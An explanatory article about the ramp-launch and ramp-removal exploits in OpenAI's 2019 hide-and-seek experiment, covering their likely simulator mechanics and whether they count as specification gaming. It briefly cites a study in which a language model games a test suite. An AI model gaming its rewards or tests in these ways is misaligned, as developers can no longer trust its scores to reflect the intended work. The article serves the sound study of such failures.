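# Ramp exploits in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment: launching over walls and removing ramps

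## What was the hide-and-seek game, and what were the agents rewarded for?

In a 2019 experiment at OpenAI, simulated agents played hide-and-seek, and the seekers learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle (the ramp launch). The hiders learned to remove ramps from the play area by exploiting contact physics, the rules by which a simulator computes forces between touching or overlapping objects (the ramp removal). AI safety researchers have listed both as examples of specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Whether the label fits is debatable, and depends on the rules of the game and what the agents were rewarded for.

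In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used hide-and-seek to see whether a contest between two teams would keep producing new tasks without anyone having to specify them. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that bring more reward, so someone has to define the reward. This can take a great deal of work for a complicated skill, and an agent that has mastered its one task has little left to improve on.

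### The arena and the actions

The game runs in MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how bodies move, collide and rest on one another. Each game has 1 to 3 hiders and 1 to 3 seekers. The arena contains 3 to 9 movable boxes, at least three of them elongated, and 2 movable ramps. It also has immovable walls and rooms, whose layout changes at random from game to game.

The physics simulation treats the agents as spheres, although OpenAI's videos show them as smiling jelly figures. An agent perceives other agents and objects only if they are in its line of sight and inside a 135-degree cone in front of it. It also receives readings from 30 range sensors spaced evenly around its body, and the time remaining before the seekers can move.

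At every time step, an agent can move, grab the closest object, and lock an object in place, in any combination. It moves by applying a force to its body along two horizontal axes and a twist about the vertical axis. Grabbing binds the agent to the object for as long as it keeps the action switched on. An agent can grab or lock only objects that are in front of it and within a small radius.

The move action has no upward component, so an agent cannot jump. It gains height only when something else pushes it up, ordinarily the slope of a ramp.

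Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. This rule strongly favours the hiders, because they can act before the seekers do. A ramp locked by a hider stays in place for the rest of the game unless a hider unlocks it. Baker and colleagues also tried giving each agent its own lock, and found that changes like this could drastically increase the amount of play needed for training.

### The reward

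Hiders are supposed to stay out of the seekers' sight, and seekers are supposed to keep hiders in view. At each scored step, every hider receives +1 if no seeker sees any hider, and −1 if a seeker sees even one of them. Every seeker receives the opposite reward.

An episode, meaning one game, lasts 240 time steps. The first 40% of it, 96 steps, is the preparation phase, when the seekers cannot move and nobody earns or loses anything. That leaves 144 scored steps, so a side's total for the game runs from −144 to +144 before penalties and discounting. If the hiders stay out of sight for *k* of the 144 steps, they finish with *k* − (144 − *k*) = 2*k* − 144 points and the seekers finish with the negative of that. A hundred steps out of sight is worth 56 points to the hiders and −56 to the seekers. (Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* has the seekers losing a point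 if they find nobody "by the end of the round", which sounds like one score per game. In the paper's mathematics the reward accrues step by step.)

Training discounts future rewards mildly, multiplying them by 0.998 for every step of delay. Viewed from the first step of the game, a point at the start of the scored phase is worth about 0.83 and a point at the very end about 0.62, so a perfect game is worth roughly 103 instead of 144. The discount rate matters mostly for the preparation phase. Agents get no reward for dragging boxes around during those 96 steps, and with a much steeper discount the later points would give them little incentive to learn to do it.

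An agent also receives −10 if it strays too far outside the play area, an 18-metre square. Baker and colleagues added this penalty "to confine agent behavior to a reasonable space". According to OpenAI's captions, reproduced in the collection *Specification Gaming Examples*, without such a penalty hiders would in rare cases take a box and run with it endlessly. As the paper describes it, the penalty in the main game applies to agents that go too far outside the area, but not to bringing objects outside. In a simpler version of the arena, which the team used for illustration, agents also lost reward for bringing an object outside.

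The agents get no reward for touching objects, building forts, or moving or climbing ramps. Boxes help hiders only by blocking lines of sight, and ramps help seekers only by leading to places with a better view. The agents can also earn rewards by blocking or opening lines of sight in other ways, including ways the designers never thought of.

### Self-play and the autocurriculum

The agents learned through self-play, without demonstrations. They trained against copies of themselves, so their opponents improved as they did. In the reported experiments, all hiders and seekers shared one set of learned parameters, but each agent acted on its own observations and memory. Training also worked with separate parameters for each agent, but it took more games.

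Self-play is an old method in game-playing programs. Quanta Magazine traces it to Gerald Tesauro, an IBM researcher whose backgammon program played older versions of itself and rivalled the best human players after more than a million games. Self-play is useful because the opponent is always of about the right strength, whereas a beginner who loses to a master every time learns little.

Competition can also change the problem an agent has to solve. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) introduced the word autocurriculum for the sequence of new problems that competing or cooperating agents set one another as each side adapts. Its first example is a solitary player who places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and once the player has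 found it there is nothing more to learn. With an opponent playing white stones, the game is close to Go, where every good plan gives the other side a reason to look for a better one. OpenAI meant hide-and-seek, with its boxes and ramps, to have this property in a world with physical objects.

### The six stages

Baker and colleagues report six stages of strategy and counter-strategy. At first the agents only run and chase. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders begin to build forts during the preparation phase by pushing boxes together, or against walls, and locking them in place. For a long time afterward, the seekers find no way in.

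After another 75 million episodes, the seekers learn to use ramps. A seeker drags a ramp to the fort, climbs it and drops in over the wall. This is ordinary ramp use, and a person looking at the arena would probably try it first.

The hiders needed only 10 million more episodes to learn ramp defence, which countered the seekers' use of ramps. Before the seekers could move, the hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them, then built their fort a safe distance away. In the simpler arena, where ramps could not be locked, the hiders pulled the ramp into their own room and then blocked the doors.

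The researchers had believed that no new strategies would follow, because the seekers could not unlock the ramp, their only climbing tool, or move it to the fort. But after a total of 380 million episodes, a fifth strategy appeared, which the team called box surfing. The seekers could still climb the locked ramp, so they brought a box to it, stepped from the ramp onto the box, and rode the box across the arena to the hiders.

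Agents can ride boxes because of how the simulation moves them. The move action applies a force directly to an agent's body, whether or not it is on the ground, so the agent doesn't have to push against anything. If it is gripping the box beneath it, the box moves too. A person standing on a crate couldn't slide it along this way, because to push herself forward she would have to push backward on the crate, and the two forces on the pair would cancel out.

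In response, the hiders learned surf defence, in which they lock every box, as well as the ramps, before they build. Quanta Magazine dates this sixth stage to 458 million games. The hiders' reward kept falling after they discovered the defence. The authors think this is probably because a team of one or two often runs out of time before it has locked everything. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

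"We were probably the most surprised to see box surfing emerge," Bowen Baker told Benson in *Scientists have created A.I. bots...*, an article for the news site Inverse. Variants of the game also surprised the team. In one, the seekers scored by collecting food, and the team expected the hiders to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in with boxes. This strategy relied on the rule that seekers can't move during that phase, and didn't require any quirk in the physics.

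The episode counts are round numbers. Adding up the first few puts ramp defence at about 110 million episodes, while elsewhere the paper gives 132.3 million for the default training set-up, reached in 34 hours. At that pace, 458 million games would take just under five days, which matches the length Baker gave Benson for the whole run, with some 4,000 games running in parallel.

The agents did not always complete the sequence. Their progress depended on the variety in the arena and the scale of training. With the walls removed, teams of one to three agents got through four stages, while one-against-one games stopped at two, with hiders running away and holding up boxes as shields. When the team cut the amount of play used for each training update to a quarter of the default or less, the agents never reached ramp defence.

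Agents that start with some knowledge of the world need far less practice. *AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from the MirroS lab, describes hide-and-seek played by pretrained foundation models, which are large models that have already learned from broad data. These agents saw the arena as rendered images and passed written lessons from one round to the next, and they began building shelters and using ramps within a handful of games. The comparison with OpenAI's hundred million games is uneven, because such a model has a fair idea of what a ramp is for before it plays, while OpenAI's agents had to find out by accident.

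The two ramp exploits are not among the six stages, although their names resemble those of two stages, ramp use and ramp defence. In ramp use, a seeker climbs the ramp and goes over the wall, whereas in the ramp launch the seeker is thrown upward. Ramp defence involves locking the ramps inside the arena, whereas ramp removal involves getting them out of it. Both exploits appear in a separate section of OpenAI's post about the experiment, "Surprising behaviors", where the captions also cover box surfing and endless running. Of those four behaviours, only box surfing is listed as a stage in the paper, with an episode count.

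## How did the agents exploit the ramps, and what in the simulation allowed it?

OpenAI described each ramp exploit in one sentence. Hiders "abuse contact physics and remove ramps from the play area", and seekers that run "at a wall with a ramp at the right angle" can "launch themselves upward". OpenAI also posted the sentence about seekers on Twitter on 17 September 2019, and wrote in another post that day that the agents ended up using tools "to break our simulated physics". Packt Hub, a technology publisher's news site, copied both ramp sentences into its article about the experiment, and two other technology news sites, The Sociable and Tech Monitor, embedded the Twitter post about seekers.

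### Launching and climbing

In the ramp launch, a seeker still has upward speed when it leaves the ramp, so it keeps rising, whereas ordinary ramp use takes it about as high as the top of the ramp.

Launching differs from ordinary ramp use only in degree. Any agent that reaches the top of a ramp at speed will fly a little, and Baker and colleagues describe seekers using ramps "to jump over obstacles" even in ordinary use. OpenAI listed the launch among its surprises, so presumably it threw agents with more force than a run-up would suggest.

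The wording doesn't specify how the seeker uses the ramp, and agents can both run up ramps and grip and move them. The seeker may run up a ramp that already stands against the wall, or it may grip the ramp and drive it into the wall, which would stop the ramp while the seeker is still moving.

### Removing and locking

Seekers can still climb a ramp that the hiders have locked, but a removed ramp is out of reach until the next game begins.

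OpenAI's sentence doesn't describe how the ramps left the play area, but press accounts do. Benson reported that the bots pushed ramps through the outside walls at certain angles, and Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek* also describes them shoving ramps through walls. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) write that the hiders pushed a ramp into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, and it went through the wall. They credit the story to OpenAI's post and to their co-author Jeff Clune, whom Baker and colleagues thank for comments on the 2019 paper.

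### Time steps and soft contacts

OpenAI published no analysis of the forces in either exploit. Any account of the mechanism is therefore a possible explanation based on how the physics engine, MuJoCo, works in general, and any speeds and distances it gives are illustrative. The *Computation* chapter of MuJoCo's documentation describes how the engine works.

MuJoCo works out the acceleration of every body from the forces on it, then moves the clock forward by a small fixed amount, the time step. In the simplest of its methods, the new velocity is the old velocity plus the acceleration times the time step, and the new position is the old position plus the new velocity times the time step. (This step is a setting of the physics engine. It is usually much shorter than a step of the game, at which the agents choose their actions.)

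The simulator computes nothing between time steps. If a ramp slides toward a wall at 5 metres per second and the time step is 0.005 seconds, the ramp moves 2.5 centimetres per step, so it can be a millimetre short of the wall at one step and 2.4 centimetres inside it at the next. MuJoCo then records a negative distance between the two surfaces and computes a force that pushes them apart.

This force has limits, because MuJoCo's contacts are soft by design. Real materials give a little under pressure, and soft contacts also lead to an optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly. Softness is no recent addition: an older edition of MuJoCo's *Computation* already has a section on the "convex soft contact model". For a single contact without friction, the optimisation comes down to a weighted average:

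*a* = (1 − *d*) *a*₀ + *d* *a*ₛ

Here *a* is the body's resulting acceleration, *a*₀ is the acceleration it would have without the wall, and *a*ₛ is the acceleration that an imaginary spring and damper would give it to get it out of the wall. The weight *d* lies between 0 and 1. A perfectly hard wall would need *d* = 1, which MuJoCo does not allow, so a steady push always moves a body slightly into the wall, and a harder push moves it in further.

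The overlap from a steady push is normally tiny. Say a hider's push would accelerate a ramp at 20 m/s² in open space, *d* is 0.9, and the spring supplies 2,500 m/s² for every metre of overlap. The ramp comes to rest when 0.1 × 20 = 0.9 × 2,500 × the overlap, so the overlap is about 0.9 millimetres.

Collisions can produce deeper overlaps, which can make the bodies separate quickly. With the same spring and no damping, a body that starts 6 centimetres inside a wall comes out at about 3 metres per second. Damping just strong enough to prevent oscillation cuts this to about 1 metre per second.

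The length of the time step also matters. If the spring is very stiff, a fast body can get well inside the wall before the spring begins to slow it, and can then come out faster than it went in. MuJoCo's documentation mentions a rebound of this kind, from springs too stiff for the time step, in its notes on a calculation method that guards against it. That method was added in September 2026, seven years after OpenAI's agents trained. The documentation also warns that, with any method, a simulation becomes unstable if the time step is too long.

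### How a slope turns a run into a launch

If we ignore friction, a contact force acts at right angles to the surface, so it points straight up on level ground and sideways on a vertical wall. On a ramp that slopes at an angle *θ*, a contact force *N* has an upward part, *N* cos *θ*, and a sideways part, *N* sin *θ*. The ramp therefore pushes a seeker upward when the seeker presses sideways against it. In an example from the documentation, an object that has sunk slightly into a soft surface rises a little when something pushes it sideways.

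The same geometry gives the launch speed. A seeker runs at speed *u* straight at a fixed ramp. The ramp cancels the part of the velocity that points into its surface, *u* sin *θ*, and leaves the part that points along it, *u* cos *θ*. The upward share of what remains is

*v* = *u* sin *θ* cos *θ*

The upward speed is zero on flat ground and against a vertical wall, and greatest on a 45-degree slope, where it is half the running speed. If the seeker also bounces off the surface, as it might when the simulator pushes it out of a deep overlap, the upward speed can be up to twice as high.

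To rise by a height *h*, a body needs an upward speed of *v* = √(2*gh*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². Rising half a metre takes about 3.1 m/s. To reach that upward speed on a 45-degree ramp, the seeker would have to run at 6.3 m/s if it did not bounce off the ramp, or 3.1 m/s if it bounced perfectly. On a 20-degree ramp, it would have to run at nearly 10 m/s without a bounce.

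The lift also depends on the seeker's heading. A seeker that approaches the ramp 60 degrees off the uphill direction gets half the lift of one heading straight uphill. OpenAI's phrase "at the right angle" is consistent with this, although it could refer to the seeker's heading, the way the ramp is turned, or both.

The launch may not require a fault in the contact physics. As in box surfing, the agent moves without having to push against anything, so a seeker can keep accelerating up a slippery ramp where a person would lose their footing. Suppose the action accelerates it at 20 m/s² and the ramp rises half a metre over one metre of ground. Starting from rest and without friction, the seeker reaches the top at 5.5 metres per second, of which about 2.5 is upward. It then rises another 30 centimetres, to 80 centimetres above the ground. Overlaps between bodies could add to this height, especially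 if the seeker has just rammed the ramp into a wall and all three are pressing against one another. OpenAI mentions contact physics only in its sentence about the hiders.

### How a ramp might get through a wall

Soft contacts explain ramp removal less completely. MuJoCo pushes overlapping bodies apart in a direction that its collision detector computes from their shapes. This direction normally points back into the arena, but it can flip once a body is so deep in the wall that the far side is closer. The contact force then pushes the body outward.

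But a ramp is large, so its front must travel a long way before the far side of the wall becomes the nearer way out. For a block of length *L* and a wall of thickness *w*, the front must be (*L* + *w*)/2 beyond the wall's inner face. That is 55 centimetres for a block a metre long and a wall 10 centimetres thick, but the steady push in the example above moved the block less than one millimetre into the wall. A small, fast object can get from one side of a thin wall to the other between two time steps, but a ramp at ordinary speeds can't.

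So something else probably helped, or the contacts in OpenAI's simulation were much softer than in the example. Up to three hiders could push together. A ramp pushed into a corner touches two walls, so MuJoCo has to balance two soft contacts against the push. The angle could also matter, because MuJoCo treats each contact as a point. If only a corner or thin edge of the ramp meets the wall, the contact force may turn or tilt the ramp without holding it back. A tilted ramp might then go over the wall instead of through it, which would also fit OpenAI's word "remove".

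The hiders' grip is another possible cause. MuJoCo can weld two bodies together, and these welds are soft in the same way as contacts. If OpenAI used these welds for the grab action, a ramp caught between a hider and a wall would settle where the forces balanced, even if that was partly inside the wall.

### What the exploits were worth

If a fort holds for the whole game, each seeker scores −144 points, before discounting and penalties. If one seeker instead gets over the wall after 44 scored steps and keeps a hider in view for the other 100, every seeker scores 100 − 44 = 56 points, because the team shares one score. The leap therefore raises each seeker's score by 200 points and lowers each hider's by the same amount.

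The seeker can gain points without landing inside the fort, because each step with a hider in view scores two points more than a step without one. Tech Monitor described the bots as launching themselves for a bird's-eye view of their opponents. If that is right, even a brief flight would raise the seeker's score. A seeker that leaves the ground at 3.1 metres per second returns to its starting height after about 0.6 seconds.

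Removing the ramps prevents seekers from using them to get over the hiders' walls. Seekers need only one ramp, so the hiders must deal with both, ideally during the preparation phase. Pushing a ramp out of the arena takes more precision than locking it, and a failed attempt leaves an unlocked ramp at the edge, where the seekers can fetch it.

Removing a ramp, unlike locking it, stops anyone from climbing it. Box surfing starts from a locked ramp, and Quanta Magazine notes that the boxes were too high to climb without a ramp, so removing both ramps should also prevent box surfing. This is an inference, because neither the paper nor OpenAI's post compares the two defences. If it is correct, hiders who removed the ramps would also not need to lock every box, which small teams often had no time to finish.

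### Boundaries, penalties and other repairs

OpenAI's team did fix another exploit, endless running. According to Dharna and colleagues, the first versions of the arena had no boundary, so a hider could use its head start to grab a wall and then run backward forever, holding the wall between itself and the seekers. The seekers never caught up, and the hiders always won. OpenAI's caption describes the hiders taking a box instead, and only "in rare cases". The wall may have been one of the elongated boxes, and the two accounts are compatible if few hiders found the trick but those that did could not lose.

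The team put walls around the play area and added the −10 penalty for leaving it. Baker and colleagues don't specify whether the penalty applies once or at every step. A single penalty would hardly have discouraged a run worth up to 144 points. The other rewards accrue at each step, and if the penalty does too, a hider loses ten times as many points for each step outside as it can gain in a step by staying hidden.

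The penalty in the main game doesn't cover objects, so a hider would not have been penalized for pushing a ramp out of the arena as long as the hider stayed inside.

The simpler version of the game, called the quadrant environment, did penalise agents for taking objects outside. Its arena has two boxes, one ramp, and a fixed room in one corner with one or two doors. OpenAI's published code builds this version and the main game from the same file with different settings.

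The paper doesn't give a reason for the rule about objects or link it to ramp removal. The rule may have been meant to stop hiders from removing ramps, since agents in the quadrant environment can't lock ramps and hiders there would have had even more reason to get rid of one. But it would equally discourage a hider from taking a box away.

A penalty can also change a strategy without ending it. In the variant where seekers collect food and hiders learned to wall them into a corner, the hiders lost a point for getting too close to the arena's walls after the preparation phase. When Baker and colleagues removed this penalty, the trap appeared after half as much training. When they applied it throughout the game, the trap took twice as long to appear, but the hiders still managed it by staying near the centre and using a long box to push the seekers into the corner.

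Neither the paper nor OpenAI's post reports a fix for the ramp launch or for ramp removal in the main game. A shorter physics time step would make contacts more accurate but slow the simulation. Halving it would roughly double the physics calculations for each step of play, and the agents needed 31.7 billion steps to learn ramp defence.

Baker and colleagues treat the problem as general. They write in their closing discussion that the agents "were very skilled at exploiting small inaccuracies in the design of the environment". Their examples are box surfing, hiders running away behind boxes, and agents taking advantage of inaccuracies in the simulated physics. They call for research into how to generate environments "without these unwanted behaviors".

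## Do the ramp exploits count as specification gaming?

Whether the ramp exploits count as specification gaming depends mostly on what outcome OpenAI intended. The exploits achieved that outcome if seekers only had to see hiders and hiders only had to stay out of sight, but not if the agents had to do so by means that would work in a physical world.

### The simulator as part of the specification

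The case for calling the ramp exploits specification gaming depends on a broad definition of "task specification". Krakovna and colleagues, writing for DeepMind, include the training environment and any auxiliary rewards, as well as the main reward. By this definition, OpenAI specified hide-and-seek through both the reward and the arena, including walls that give a little under pressure. An agent that exploits a mistake in the arena is therefore gaming the specification, even if the reward has no flaw.

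*Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity* counts exploiting simulator bugs as a class of specification gaming. Its example is a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. *Specification Gaming Examples* attributes the slide to a quirk in the Box2D physics engine, where pushing one leg into the other produced "phantom forces" that moved the robot along. Ramp removal looks very similar, with a ramp and a wall in place of the two legs.

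Krakovna and colleagues argue that the same problem can arise outside simulations, even though real legs and walls have no such bugs. They think the underlying fault is "a failure of abstraction" rather than the bug itself. The designer left out some detail, and the agent's success came to depend on it. They imagine a system that optimises real traffic, whose designers assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes. If it has one, a sufficiently clever agent could discover and exploit it. The designers probably never considered that possibility, but they would still have misspecified the task.

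OpenAI's team presumably made assumptions of this kind about ramps, such as that walls around the play area would keep the ramps in. They may also have assumed that a seeker using a ramp would rise only about as high as the ramp's top. The way the agents move could make that second assumption false even with perfect contact physics, so the argument applies to the ramp launch whether or not it involved a bug.

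The traffic example differs from the ramp exploits in one respect. A flaw in routing software is part of the world where the traffic system has to work, and exploiting it would affect real drivers. The flaws in OpenAI's arena existed only in simulation, the only place OpenAI trained and tested the agents.

### Was anything wrong with the reward?

The obvious objection to calling the ramp exploits specification gaming is that the reward measured exactly what its designers intended. A seeker in mid-air above a wall can actually see the hider, and hiders who get rid of the ramps are actually hidden if the seekers can't see into the fort. Someone who knew only the rules of hide-and-seek would award the same points.

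In the standard examples of specification gaming, an agent gets a high score without achieving the intended goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a high score would reflect a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track.

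That boat would not satisfy anyone who wanted it to win the race, whereas a team that wanted seekers to find hiders got what it wanted. The fixes would also differ. Rewarding the boat for finishing instead of hitting targets would remove the incentive to circle. In hide-and-seek, a better measure of who can see whom would not have stopped the ramp launch. OpenAI would have had to change the physics or make the reward depend on how the seeker got its view.

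Krakovna and colleagues' definition allows this objection because it depends on the "intended outcome". Their sliding robot is easier to classify than the ramp exploits, since walking is a particular way of moving and a robot that slides has failed at the task, while hide-and-seek doesn't specify how to get over a wall. Dharna and colleagues accept that the objective may be accurate in cases like this, but still classify them as reward hacking, a term that they and many others use interchangeably with specification gaming.

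*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) gives a more recent definition that avoids the question of outcomes. Under this definition, an action games the specification if it scores highly and the developers or users did not intend it. In one of the paper's experiments, a language model has to write code that passes a set of tests, one of which expects a wrong answer. A model that passes every test, including that one, has gamed the specification.

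By this standard, the ramp exploits almost certainly count. OpenAI introduced them as cases in which agents exploit the environment or the physics engine "in an unintended way". It is also fairly safe to infer that they scored highly, since training would be unlikely to have preserved habits that lost the agents points.

### Applying a formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They compare two reward functions: a proxy, which the agent trains on, and the true reward, which captures what the designers care about. A policy, written π, is an agent's complete rule for choosing actions. Let *J*₁(π) be the total proxy reward that a policy earns on average, and *J*₂(π) the total true reward. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

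*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The boat race, which Skalse and colleagues use as their opening example, easily fits this description because a boat that switches from racing to circling scores more points but no longer finishes the race.

In hide-and-seek, the proxy reward is the visibility reward. If the true goal is to win the game, the true reward is the same function. A change in policy then can't raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, so nothing the agents do can count as hacking, however bizarre it looks.

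Suppose instead that the true goal is to win by physically plausible play, so that a seeker earns no credit for a view it gained by launching itself. Here are the scores of three imaginary seekers playing against the same hiders, before discounting:

| What the seeker does | Visibility reward | Reward for plausible play |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs a ramp and sees a hider after 64 scored steps | 16 | 16 |
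| Launches itself and sees a hider after 44 scored steps | 56 | −144 |
| Never sees a hider | −144 | −144 |

Switching from climbing to launching raises the visibility reward by 40 points and lowers the reward for plausible play by 160, so the two rewards are hackable. The same reasoning applies to hiders who push the ramps through a wall when they could have won by locking them.

The result is different for a seeker that had no other way to see the hiders. Launching itself raises its visibility reward by 200 points and leaves its reward for plausible play at −144. Because neither reward falls, switching to launching is not an instance of hacking.

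The mathematics doesn't quite fit this case. Skalse and colleagues consider a single agent in an environment with finitely many states, so applying their work here means treating the other team's behaviour as a fixed part of the environment. But both teams kept learning during the experiment.

The term "hackable" is also weaker than it sounds. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if an agent can use any policy, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them ranks all policies equal. The visibility reward would therefore be hackable if OpenAI cared even slightly about almost anything else, such as how tidy the forts were. Skalse and colleagues caution that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related criticism that knowing two rewards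 are hackable does not show whether a particular trained policy does well or badly.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking based on how optimisation affects performance. The proxy must correlate with the true reward while the agent follows a reference policy. In the formal version in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

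A natural reference policy for hide-and-seek is a seeker that climbs ramps and has never discovered the launch. For this seeker, the visibility reward and the reward for plausible play agree at every step, so they are perfectly correlated. If the policy that maximises visibility is the launcher in the table, true reward falls from 16 to −144, and the launch is reward hacking. If that policy launches the seeker only when there is no ordinary way to see a hider, true reward doesn't fall, and the launch is not reward hacking. OpenAI did not report how often seekers launched themselves or what they would otherwise have done, so there is no way to tell which case applies.

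### A correct reward in an incorrect simulator

*Model exploitation* may be a better name for what happened. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it by analogy with Skalse and colleagues' definition, but keeps the reward fixed and compares two versions of the environment's dynamics (the rules for what happens after each action). The two versions are exploitable if one policy does better than another under one version but worse under the other.

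OpenAI's simulator can be compared with an accurate version in which launches fail. The launcher earns 56 points in OpenAI's simulator and −144 in the accurate one, while the climber earns 16 in both. Someone who thinks the reward was faultless can therefore still call the ramp launch an exploit.

The paper also proves that every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking, though the reverse is not true. This does not settle whether the label applies, because the proof constructs a second reward function from the difference in how often the two policies visit each situation and take each action there. That function need not resemble anything the designers wanted.

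Model exploitation also requires a second set of dynamics to compare with the simulator's. A robot that trains in simulation and then works in a warehouse can be compared against the warehouse's real physics. OpenAI's agents never left MuJoCo, so any "accurate" simulator used for comparison is only a guess at what the designers had in mind.

### The awkward case of box surfing

If the ramp exploits count as specification gaming, box surfing may count too. OpenAI listed it both as one of the six stages that were the experiment's main result and as one of the surprising behaviours. Baker and colleagues call box surfing unwanted in their closing discussion, but Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team found it exciting.

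Box surfing is as impossible for a person as shoving a ramp through a solid wall, so physics gives little reason to judge it more leniently. Surfing results from a deliberate choice about how agents move, whereas ramp removal seems to depend on contact physics. This difference does not affect Krakovna and colleagues' argument, because the designers failed to foresee the consequences in both cases. If the true goal is plausible play, seekers should get no more credit for seeing hiders by surfing than by launching over a wall.

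Box surfing and ramp removal may differ more in their effect on the experiment. If the intended outcome was a long autocurriculum, box surfing helped by giving the hiders a new problem to solve, whereas ramp removal worked against that outcome because it could have ended the sequence of strategies early by preventing surfing. The ramp launch probably mattered less, because hiders who locked the ramps far from their fort had already dealt with it.

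However, the team wanted more than a long sequence. Baker and colleagues present hide-and-seek as evidence that this kind of training can produce "physically grounded and human-relevant behavior", and building a fort fits that description much better than riding a box does.

Whether box surfing counts as specification gaming can depend on whether the definition says "undesired" or "unintended". Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues use "undesired" in their introduction but "unintended" in the definition they apply. Box surfing was plainly unintended, since OpenAI wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the six strategies. It counts as undesired only if one gives the paper's closing discussion more weight than Baker's remark to Quanta.

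### A spectrum with no dividing line

Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable, and write that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". Their undesirable example is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down. Their desirable example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts and was pivotal in the game.

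Move 37 is easy to classify because its rules define Go completely, so a program that follows them can't be exploiting a difference between simulated Go and real Go. Hide-and-seek in MuJoCo represents a game between physical bodies, so a strategy can work very well in the simulation but be impossible in the physical game. Pushing a ramp through a wall is a clear example. The ramp launch is harder to classify, since it may be only an exaggerated form of jumping off a ramp.

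How to classify a behaviour also depends on the purpose of the work. In research on learning algorithms, the aim is to build an agent that achieves whatever objective it is given. Krakovna and colleagues call specification gaming "a good sign" in that setting, because the agent has found a new way to achieve its objective. When the aim is to build an agent that does a particular job as intended, the same behaviour is a problem, and they attribute it to the task specification rather than the learning algorithm.

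OpenAI's experiment was mainly research on learning algorithms. For that purpose the ramp launch was a success, because training revealed something about the arena that its builders had missed. It would be a failure if a company used the same simulator to train search robots for real buildings, because the robots could learn to rely on a launch that doesn't work there.

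## How are the ramp exploits cited, and how good is the evidence behind the citations?

The ramp exploits entered the AI safety literature through a list kept by Victoria Krakovna, a Google DeepMind researcher and lead author of the 2020 essay on specification gaming. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public copy of that list, has one entry for hide-and-seek. The entry repeats OpenAI's four captions, two of which are about ramps, almost word for word. It links to OpenAI's post and credits Gwern Branwen, a writer who had been collecting similar cases.

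### From OpenAI's post to the lists

Branwen's collection is at the end of the essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. Its entry on hide-and-seek quotes a passage from the paper about box surfing and the hiders' response to it, but doesn't mention either ramp exploit. Unless Branwen has since shortened the entry, Krakovna got the tip from Branwen but took the sentences about ramps directly from OpenAI.

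Krakovna's entry introduces all four behaviours as ways to "exploit the physics simulator". That is too broad, because endless running requires only an arena with no edge and no penalty for leaving it, not a fault in the physics.

Under Krakovna's criteria, a behaviour belongs on the list only if it fits the definition of specification gaming and is clearly a hack, not merely a surprising or poor solution. Whether box surfing or the ramp launch meets these criteria depends on what OpenAI wanted, which is disputed, and the entry contains no argument on this point.

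The screening was also light. The list began in April 2018 with 30 examples gathered from earlier lists, and readers submitted more through a form. Krakovna had spent roughly ten hours on it by the time it reached about 50 examples, which is enough time to decide whether each description fits a definition but not to check whether it is accurate.

This may not matter much for Krakovna's purpose. People who hear of one case tend to reply that the designer could simply close the loophole, but Krakovna found that this reply stops being convincing once they see fifty. An argument based on the number of cases still holds if one or two turn out to be rarer or stranger than they sound. Someone who cites only the ramp exploits needs better evidence for them.

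### What later works took from the experiment

Later papers have mostly cited the two of OpenAI's four behaviours that don't involve ramps. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) cites endless running, and *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) cites box surfing. Dharna and colleagues describe both, along with ramp removal. None of the three papers mentions the ramp launch.

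Pan and colleagues study agents that exploit mistakes in a reward function, so a missing penalty suits them better as an example than a ramp that slips through a wall. They use hide-and-seek as one of several cases showing that reward hacking had been "widely observed, but not yet systematically studied". Their summary makes a small error in giving the number of agents as three to six, since teams of one to three on each side make two to six. They also write that hiders "learn to endlessly run" when there is no penalty, but leave out OpenAI's qualification that this happened in rare cases.

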